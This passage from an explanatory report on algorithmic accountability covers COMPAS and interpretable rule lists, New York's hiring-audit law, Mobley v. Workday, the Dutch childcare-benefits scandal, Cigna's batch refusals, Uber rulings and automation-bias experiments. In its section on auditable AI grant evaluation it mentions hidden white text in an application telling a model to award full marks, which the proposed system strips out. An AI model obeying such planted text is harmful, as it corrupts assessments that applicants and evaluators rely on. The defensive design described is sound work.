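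The lists also reproduced the racial gaps in COMPAS's errors, although they did not use race. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records, averaging 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Angelino and colleagues suggest that these differences may also explain the gaps in COMPAS. ProPublica had found that black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a medium or high score after accounting for age, record, sex and later reoffending. But it had divided ages into only three bands, which may hide differences among the youngest defendants. Without COMPAS's formula, outsiders cannot determine whether age and record explain the gaps.

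### The argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist and co-creator of CORELS, argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of producing post-hoc explanations of opaque ones. Post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so they will sometimes misstate why it produced a result. With a rule list, the rule that applied is the reason for the result. If a short list predicts as well as the opaque model, switching does not reduce accuracy.

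Simple models also leave less room for clerical errors. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers, many of which nobody can verify. A sample questionnaire asks whether drugs are easy to get in the defendant's neighbourhood and whether the defendant's mother was ever arrested. Angelino and colleagues point out that officials have made mistakes in serious criminal cases even with a published score that uses only nine factors. Busuioc recommends that public bodies prefer interpretable models because officials must be able to oversee their systems and explain decisions to citizens.

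The COMPAS result is weaker support for this view than it first appears. Angelino and colleagues also tried eight other ways of building a model, some much more complex, and found no significant differences in accuracy. This may reflect the difficulty of predicting an arrest more than the power of simple rules. Under the 2019 correction to ProPublica's data, 36.2 per cent of people reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 63.8 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than COMPAS or CORELS. That prediction would be useless for finding the people who do reoffend, but the comparison shows how little predictive information either tool had.

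CORELS was designed for problems of moderate size that use tables of categories, such as age bands and numbers of offences. Its success there does not show that a short list of rules could read a medical scan, so whether a simple model is accurate enough has to be tested for each task. For decisions based on such tables, the evidence that simple models are accurate enough has grown since 2017. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) cites newer methods that find small models about as accurate as opaque ones.

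Another reply is that a simple rule can still be bad. Robodebt's averaging was easier to follow than any rule CORELS produces, but the people who saw its faults could not stop it.

### Simple rules that stay secret

Companies object to simple models because a competitor can copy a short rule as soon as it is published, and may be able to reconstruct an unpublished one from the explanations given to customers. Zhong and colleagues worry that lenders will therefore keep using opaque models. Their proposed method, Faithful Defense, gives each refused applicant a true explanation while revealing as little as possible about the rest of the model.

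Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. If it told a 19-year-old applicant this, a competitor would then know the whole rule. Under Faithful Defense, the lender might instead say that it refuses people aged 20 or under with an income below $5,000. This is true, since the lender refuses everyone who fits that description, but a competitor couldn't tell from it how the lender treats older people with the same income.

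Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit data, with a simulated attacker who could submit 2,000 applications and study the replies. On two of them, the explanations made the model harder to copy than a statement of the rule that applied would have. Sometimes the attacker learned hardly more than from refusals with no explanation. The descriptions never fitted anyone the model would have approved, while those produced by LIME, the post-hoc method described earlier, fitted 3 to 20 per cent of such people, depending on the data.

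The explanation could still mislead the 19-year-old. Because it mentions age, the applicant might wait until 21 to reapply, or might complain of age discrimination, although age played no part in the refusal. Zhong and colleagues consider the explanation faithful because the lender could split its rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone older without changing any decision. That is logically correct, but someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which facts made the difference.

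The method also hinders applicants who pool their results to look for discrimination, as Stewart wants them to, because they would learn as little as the simulated attacker. An auditor with direct access to the model could avoid this problem, but the lender would have to grant that access voluntarily or be legally required to.

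## New York City's hiring law: audits of automated hiring tools

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to make companies obtain bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded. The law requires outside audits of tools that screen people for jobs or promotions.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars an employer from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool's use and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a new violation.

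### The impact ratio

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups, and of combinations of these, such as Asian women. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate.

Suppose a tool screens 200 men and 200 women for interviews, and selects 80 of the men and 56 of the women.

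- Selection rate for men: 80 / 200 = 40 per cent
- Selection rate for women: 56 / 200 = 28 per cent
- Impact ratio for women: 28 / 40 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests possible discrimination and calls for a closer look. The tool in the example would have had to select 64 women to reach 0.80. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. The employer must publish the 0.70 ratio and may then keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms in its guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that an employer need not take any specific action after an audit, although federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

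A ratio of 0.70 does not prove discrimination under those laws. The same ratio could result if fewer of the women held a licence that the job requires, or if the tool marked them down for career breaks that have no bearing on the work. The ratio also measures only one kind of fairness, and the COMPAS dispute showed that a tool can satisfy one measure and fail another.

A good ratio can be misleading too. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants. Suppose half of the 200 men and half of the 200 women score above it, so the ratio is a perfect 1.00. The employer then interviews only the 40 highest scorers, of whom 30 are men. The interview rate is 15 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women, a ratio of 0.33. The minimum audit would not include this calculation.

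The rules also let employers pool their data if they use the same tool. One employer might select 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. If the others in the pool select 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, the pooled ratio is 0.95. The first employer can publish that figure if it contributed its own data.

Small groups cause a different problem, because a single selection can change their ratio considerably. In an illustration that the City of New York included in its rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, the most selected group. Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's gives a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary must justify the omission and give the group's size and its selection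 or scoring rate. This avoids unreliable ratios, but readers must compare the rates of the smallest groups themselves. In the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, a fifth of the ratios were missing for this reason, and most of those concerned Indigenous people.

### How employers can place themselves outside the law

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

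An employer that gives equal weight to the tool's score and a recruiter's opinion therefore seems to need no audit, while one that uses the same software but gives the score 60 per cent of the weight would need one. Applicants can't see which weights an employer uses, and the law gives them no procedure for disputing the employer's account. The official weights may also understate the tool's influence, since a recruiter who sees the score first may form an opinion to match it.

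The rules also exclude any tool for which people, rather than a computer, chose all the factors and their weights. An employer that ranked applicants with a handwritten points table like the one at Lind's bank would not need an audit, however unfair the table was. The law also does not apply when an employer searches old CVs for people it might invite to apply.

### A search of 391 employers' websites

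In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices on the websites of 391 employers, drawn mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes.

They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

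These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have posted a report where the students could not find it, or sent notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance" because a missing report does not show whether an employer complied.

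The published results were suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.80, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would have ratios below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.80, and the researchers could not find out why.

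An employer whose audit gives a poor result has a good reason not to publish it. Publishing it could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's maximum penalty of about $547,500 a year. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

### Enforcement since 2023

The city relied on complaints to find violations. Its guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

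In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the first two years. Of the test calls about hiring tools that the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's information line, 75 per cent never reached the department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had not consulted the city's own technology office or used its own review workbook.

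The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Unlike a published audit, a demonstration could help test an employer's claim that its tool falls outside the law.

The department has since become more assertive. In November, the law firm WilmerHale warned clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became commissioner that year. The firm advised companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine spoke at a City Council hearing on AI in October, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his strategy emphasises enforcing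 existing laws. More inspectors may find more missing audits, but unless the city changes its definition, an employer can still avoid the law by giving the score less weight.

### The records an auditor needs

An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from little more than a count of applicants and selections, but needs much more information to find out why a tool rejected someone. Suppose an employer rejects Helen Marsh, a hypothetical 54-year-old accountant, in March after its software scores her CV, and an auditor investigates in December.

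| What the auditor needs | What it could show about Marsh's rejection |
|---|---|
| Logs | What the software read from her CV, what score it gave her and what the recruiter did next |
| Stored versions of the model | Whether the model available in December is the one that scored her in March |
| Test access | Whether her score changes if only her graduation year changes |
| Data on outcomes | Whether the employer selects fewer older applicants, and whether people with high scores do the job better |

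The data in the last row can never be complete, because employers, like banks, never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes a framework for deciding which records to keep. It calls a process reviewable if its records let someone examine both individual decisions and the process as a whole. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which judges look at how an official reached a decision as well as at the result. The records should therefore start when an organisation commissions a system and continue through the choice of training data, testing, everyday use and any later investigation. In Marsh's case they would include the employer's reasons for buying the software and its instructions to recruiters on using the scores.

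Companies sometimes hide this information to protect their business. Cobbe and colleagues point out that it can also be missing because nobody thought to record it, which they call unwitting opacity. A court can order an employer to disclose secret records, but not records that were never made. Recording everything doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor can miss the relevant page among thousands of irrelevant ones.

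*Can AI be Auditable?* explains why good records are rare. AI developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as slow and optional, and few rules specify what they must write down. According to the chapter, a company's own auditors can examine the code and training data before release, but companies rarely share the findings. Outside auditors are more credible, but if they start only after release, a fault may harm people before anyone corrects it.

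New York's rules deal mainly with the auditor's independence and the selection figures. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors in advance. The rules do not require anyone to keep old versions of a model or let the auditor run it. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that they and their auditors usually lack direct access to the vendor's software and training data.

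### Testing from outside and testing the model

Some tests do not need the employer's cooperation. A researcher could send an employer 500 pairs of invented applications, with each pair identical except for the graduation year. If 75 of the younger-looking applicants and 40 of the older-looking ones get interviews, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researcher could not tell whether the software or the recruiters had caused it.

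An auditor with access to the model could run the same 500 pairs through it. If both applications in each pair always got the same score, the recruiters would be the likely cause of the unequal treatment. The employer would have passed an audit of the model alone, despite treating older applicants worse. The two tests together can locate the fault, and logs of what recruiters did with each score could confirm it.

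Both tests compare applicants who differ in only one respect, so they show what caused a disparity better than the impact ratio, which compares real groups whose members differ in many respects. But the tests reveal only the effects of what the tester thinks to vary. For example, nobody may suspect that a tool marks down applicants from certain postcodes until an audit finds a low impact ratio for one ethnic group.

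### Proving which model made a decision

Vendors resist giving access because it could expose their models. Public bodies also worry that applicants would learn to tailor their applications to the software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes a way for a funding agency to prove which model assessed an application while keeping the model secret.

The agency would run the model in a sealed-off part of a computer chip, where even the computer's operator cannot read or alter it. The process has four main steps:

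1. The agency publishes a hash of the approved model, scoring criteria and instructions. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code.
2. When the system starts, the chip calculates the hash of what it has actually loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An outside verifier compares this hash with the published one.
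3. The system removes hidden text from the application, such as white lettering that tells the model to award full marks, and keeps a record of what it found. It also records hashes of the original file and the cleaned version.
4. The model produces its assessment, and the system signs and timestamps a record that links the assessment to the application and the model.

If someone at the agency later raised a score or swapped the model, the hashes would no longer match. This procedure, called remote attestation, would show whether the model in December is the one that scored Marsh in March, which is one of the questions about her rejection. It would do so without showing her or the auditor how the model works.

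But the record proves only that the approved model assessed Marsh. If that model marks down older applicants, it will have marked Marsh down too. The record also ends before the human panel makes its decision. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever maintains the list of approved hashes. The proposal recommends that someone other than the agency maintain the list. A zero-knowledge proof, which is purely mathematical, would remove the need to trust the chip, but according to the proposal it is far too slow for large language models at present.

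### Why a passed audit does not help a rejected applicant

Suppose the employer's audit gives ratios above 0.95 for every group. The software still misread the dates on Marsh's CV and recorded a nine-year gap in her career. One misread CV among thousands hardly affects a ratio, so the audit and her complaint are both correct.

Local Law 144 gives her little to act on. She can find out what the tool assesses and, by writing to the employer, what type of data it collects. The law does not entitle her to see her score or the entry with the false gap, or to get a review by a person. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but under the city's rules the employer does not have to provide one.

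A failed audit would not give her a remedy either. In the earlier example, the tool rejected 144 of 200 women. If it had selected women at the same rate as men, 24 more would have got an interview, but no one can tell from the ratio which 24. Each of the 144 would still need evidence about her own application.

In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) distinguish rules that make AI systems visible to the state from rules that let an affected person challenge a decision and have it corrected. They suggest asking of any rule where a person can complain and who has the authority to correct the harm. They note that New York's audit law, Local Law 144, left remedies to other mechanisms. The city sends discrimination complaints to its Commission on Human Rights, and the law preserves any right an applicant already has to sue.

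### Mobley v. Workday

The largest test of that route is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

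Mobley's case covers age and disability, which New York's audits do not measure. Mobley is also suing the vendor, while the city holds employers responsible for the audits. Litigation can also give applicants access to evidence they would never otherwise see. The Houston teachers' expert, for example, got far more access to the rating software than any teacher had.

In May 2025 the federal court in California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, so that other applicants could hear about it and join. More than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

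Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two Workday filings from 10 November. One opposes the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes of applicants, which Workday says could include millions of people, in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. The other asks the judge to dissolve the existing age-discrimination collective. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether and how to use them.

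Members of the age collective must show that Workday's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and the company says there is no evidence that it did. An applicant who received only a rejection email cannot settle the question without logs showing which features each employer had switched on and what those features did with each application.

The argument about who decided also resembles the gap in New York's law. An employer can avoid an audit by saying the tool was only one factor, while the vendor says the employer made the decision. Since October 2026, Connecticut has partly addressed this problem by barring employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

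A victory for Mobley would not necessarily help someone like Marsh. If the software misreads dates on all kinds of CVs, her false gap is a clerical error, not age discrimination. She would have a claim only if the mistake affected older applicants more, perhaps because they have longer CVs, and she would need other people's records to prove it.

No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The judge is due to hear the motion to dissolve the collective of applicants claiming age discrimination on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins the motion, the 15,000 applicants would have to pursue their claims individually.

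## Human reviewers in Dutch benefits, American health insurance and ride-hailing

Workday argues that its customers made the hiring decisions. An organisation can similarly argue that its own staff made its decisions, because an employee approved each one. The Dutch benefits agency, the American insurer Cigna and the ride-hailing company Uber all had such employees, but it is doubtful how much oversight they provided.

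### Dutch benefits: cases flagged without a reason

Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of childcare, up to 96 per cent if their income is low. The government pays in advance and works out the exact amount they are owed later, so parents may have to repay money they have already spent.

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits agency, then part of the tax administration, used a risk model to check claims for childcare and rent benefits. Each month the model compared new applications and changes with past ones that had proved correct or incorrect. It gave points for several dozen risk factors, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

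In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2022), a set of written answers to parliament, the government said that officials, not the model, always decided who received benefits. The officials received each case with only a citizen service number, and nobody told them why the model had selected it.

The government pointed out that officials could not use such a number to tell people apart. Hiding the reason may have prevented some prejudice, since an official who knew that foreign citizenship had raised a score might have treated the applicant with more suspicion. But it also meant that officials could not object when citizenship had raised a score.

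The selection would have been unfair even if officials had reviewed every case correctly. Suppose 10,000 citizens and 10,000 non-citizens apply, and 10 per cent of each group make a mistake. The model picks 200 citizens and 1,000 non-citizens, and it is no better than chance at finding mistakes within each group. Officials who judge every case correctly will reduce the benefits of 20 citizens and 100 non-citizens. Each reduction is justified, but non-citizens are five times as likely to face one.

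The agency could not explain why it had used citizenship as a risk factor, because nobody had recorded the reasons for choosing the factors. A later analysis found that another factor, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality.

### What the reviews led to

*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits agency, examined what happened after the model selected an application. The model had selected nearly 93,000, about 26,000 of them for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of cases and left it unchanged or raised it in the rest, which suggests that they did not simply treat selection as proof of an error.

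The reviews look worse in the case files. The study sampled 100 childcare cases in which officials had stopped the benefit after the model selected the case. They had written to 92 of the applicants for information. Of the 88 who did not reply in full, only 6 got a reminder. In some of the agency's procedures, staff stopped the benefit as they sent the reminder, although the law required them to wait until the reminder's deadline had passed.

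Thirty of the 100 applicants filed an objection or asked for a revision, and 21 succeeded. Some may have won by sending documents the official had never seen, so a successful challenge does not always mean the official misjudged the evidence. The successful challenges suggest that a reminder or phone call could have prevented some of the stopped payments.

The study found no sign that officials treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected for other checks. But the agency applied the rules strictly to everyone until the end of 2019, so officials could still have treated both groups harshly. The study also did not assess whether individual decisions were correct, and its comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable.

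Amnesty International reports that a missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare bill was enough for the agency to reclaim everything a family had received, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. If officials labelled parents as fraudsters and the debt exceeded €3,000, the agency assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments. Some families lost their homes. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

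The agency also had a financial reason to find errors. It had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, and it recovered nothing when an official accepted a parent's explanation.

The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent wrongly accused of fraud. The model was only one part of the scandal. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected, the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims.

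### Fines for misusing personal data

The Dutch data protection authority began investigating in 2017, after a tip-off about the agency's use of nationality. That July, the tax administration told the authority that nationality was not a criterion for selecting people for checks. In April 2019 the agency's director admitted that the administration's answers had not been correct and complete. The authority visited the agency's offices, inspected its systems and questioned staff.

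The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* found three unlawful uses of nationality data. The benefits agency had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used citizenship in the risk model, and used nationality to search for organised fraud. The authority held that the last two were also discriminatory. In December 2021 it fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the data, €2.75 million.

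A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in April 2022 for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that the tax administration had kept for more than six years. The list contained 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists inaccurate data and poor security among the violations.

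Both fines were for the handling of personal data, not for careless reviews, and the money came from public funds. The authority has since turned to how people are selected for checks. In August 2025 it asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 of the GDPR and other rules, according to Belastingdienst's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). If choosing whom to investigate can be an automated decision, an official's later review of the application may not take that choice outside Article 22.

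### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per refusal

Dutch officials opened the file, but doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, could refuse payment without doing so, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023. Cigna had a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and a doctor employed by Cigna signed the refusals in batches.

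Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Reviews of five minutes each would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals.

One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in those two months. Working eight hours every weekday on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. One claim she had refused was from Nick van Terheyden, a physician, for a $350 vitamin D test. Her letter said the test was not medically necessary, although it had confirmed that he had a deficiency.

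Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. Van Terheyden then used his right to an independent review. An outside doctor read his records and found the test justified. Cigna paid more than seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. It is also unclear how many claims the system approved, so the 300,000 refusals do not give a refusal rate.

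The PXDX list was a simple rule, and a doctor could easily have seen why it flagged a claim. But a list of diagnoses and tests could not show whether a particular patient was an exception. A doctor would have had to read the file to find out, which would have undermined the purpose of the system. Former executives said an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, so fully reviewing each claim could have cost more than refusing it saved.

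### The lawsuit and the new state laws

Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, brought a class action in federal court in California. They argued that Cigna had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of claims, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed.

Several states have since passed laws on the use of AI in such decisions. Under a California law in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the decision must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

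A law that required only a doctor's signature would have changed little at Cigna, because doctors already signed the refusals. The duty to consider each patient individually would rule out signing them 50 at a time. State insurance laws generally don't apply when an employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan, a common arrangement in the United States.

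### Uber and Ola: a symbolic act

Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. When the drivers asked for an explanation under the GDPR, Uber replied that the decisions were not solely automated because its risk team had examined each case. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had also not given the drivers a chance to tell the reviewers their side. A driver accused of faking trips might have an innocent explanation for an unusual route, but a reviewer who sees only the data behind the alert would not hear it.

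The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions, with a penalty for each day it failed to comply. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not told two drivers enough, and by then the penalties had reached €584,000. Separately, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €10 million in January 2024 for making it unnecessarily difficult for drivers to see their data and for giving them incomplete information about how it handled the data.

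The appeal court also ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to tell drivers more about the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it had created for them.

The rulings entitled drivers to an explanation but did not decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. Uber could have been right that a driver committed fraud and still have failed to review the case properly.

### What a reviewer needs

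The three cases suggest that a reviewer's approval can protect people only if five conditions are met. The reviewer needs relevant information, enough time to consider it, the competence to judge it and the authority to reach a different decision. The reviewer must also be no worse off for disagreeing with the software.

| Condition | Dutch benefits officials | Cigna's doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Saw the application, but not why the model had selected it | Did not see the patient's file, according to former employees |
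| Time | Unknown | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Competence | Trained to apply the benefit rules | Qualified doctors who did not use their medical judgement |
| Authority | Could leave the benefit unchanged or raise it | Had the formal power to decide |
| No cost for disagreeing | Worked for an agency that had to recover money | Received monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared |

Having one of these does not make up for lacking another. Cigna's doctors were highly qualified, but their training could not help them judge files they had not opened. An official with a complete file and an hour to read it may still approve a bad decision if the law or a manager leaves no alternative, as in the manual version of Robodebt.

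Giving reviewers more authority can also cause problems. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) consider job centres where software recommends training for unemployed people and an adviser makes the final choice. Policymakers might have set up the software to help a disadvantaged group, but an adviser who doesn't know this could give the training places to the people most likely to find work. In an experiment on a standard dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues found that reviewers could substantially change the overall results even when they could alter only a limited number of recommendations. They conclude that organisations must clearly define the reviewers' role and tell them what the system is meant to achieve.

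Reviewers therefore need rules for when to depart from a recommendation, and they should record their reasons. Otherwise an official's prejudice could pass for independent judgement.

### When the law counts a review as human

European data protection regulators adopted guidelines on this question in 2018. They require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements directly cover three of the five conditions. The guidelines do not specify how long a review should take or prohibit targets that reward speed, although very short reviews or such targets could be evidence that the involvement was only a token gesture.

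Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test: a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

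The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, gives more practical advice in its guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act. It says reviewers should weigh and interpret a system's recommendation and consider other factors too. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated.

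This classification matters because many of the safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. Britain's safeguards resemble those in Article 22, including the right to contest the decision. A token reviewer can therefore leave someone worse off than no reviewer, because the organisation can claim that the safeguards don't apply. The 2025 Act makes this claim matter more, but less than it might seem, because it also allows solely automated decisions in more circumstances than before, provided the safeguards are in place.

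People affected by a decision may value explanations and a chance to appeal more than a reviewer they never meet. An online study in Yurrita Semperena's thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), found that both safeguards made people see a decision process as fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. A later study in the thesis did find that human intervention helped, and that people's views depended partly on who the decision-maker was.

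### Checking whether approval was real

An organisation's records can help show whether its reviewers examined recommendations before signing them. The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A rate near zero suggests that reviewers approve recommendations without examining them, but it could also mean that the software is nearly always right. To tell the difference, an auditor has to check a random sample of the decisions that reviewers approved.

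Suppose the software at each of two insurers recommends 10,000 refusals, and each insurer's doctors rightly overturn 100 of them. Independent doctors then examine 500 of the remaining refusals at each insurer.

| | First insurer | Second insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals in the sample of 500 | 60 | 1 |
| Estimated wrong refusals among the remaining 9,900 | 1,188 | 20 |
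| Estimated share of wrong recommendations that the doctors caught | 8% | 83% |

The two insurers' override rates are identical, but the first insurer's doctors missed most of the errors. The second insurer's figures are rough because they depend on a single wrong refusal. A high override rate can also be misleading. The Dutch officials often left a benefit unchanged, yet many of the parents who challenged a stopped payment won.

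Review times are useful mainly for exposing the worst cases. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor may also leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it. A short review may be adequate if the claim is an obvious duplicate. Logs of which documents the reviewer opened are better evidence. An auditor should also ask whether managers penalise reviewers who work slowly or disagree often.

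Appeals can reveal what these records leave out. Van Terheyden's appeal exposed both the original refusal and the second Cigna doctor's weak reasoning. But few people appeal. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to challenge a PXDX refusal, and the nearly 93,000 applications the Dutch model selected led to about 3,700 formal objections, or 4 per cent.

If 5 per cent of patients appeal and all of them win, the company can still report that 95 per cent of its refusals stood. The success rate among people who appeal can overstate how often refusals are wrong, because those with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. An auditor can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

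## Experiments on whether people catch an algorithm's errors

Cigna's doctors refused claims without opening the patient's file. But even overseers who open the file and have time to read it may not spot more wrong recommendations when they can see the model's whole rule than when they see only a score. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same recommendations and varying what else they see, and have mostly found that seeing the rule does not help.

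The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

### An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features. Some participants could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment.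 Differences in behaviour therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For twelve new apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price.

People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's output. On ordinary apartments, though, they followed the model no more closely than people who used an eight-feature version with its formula hidden. Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate on average than the participants.

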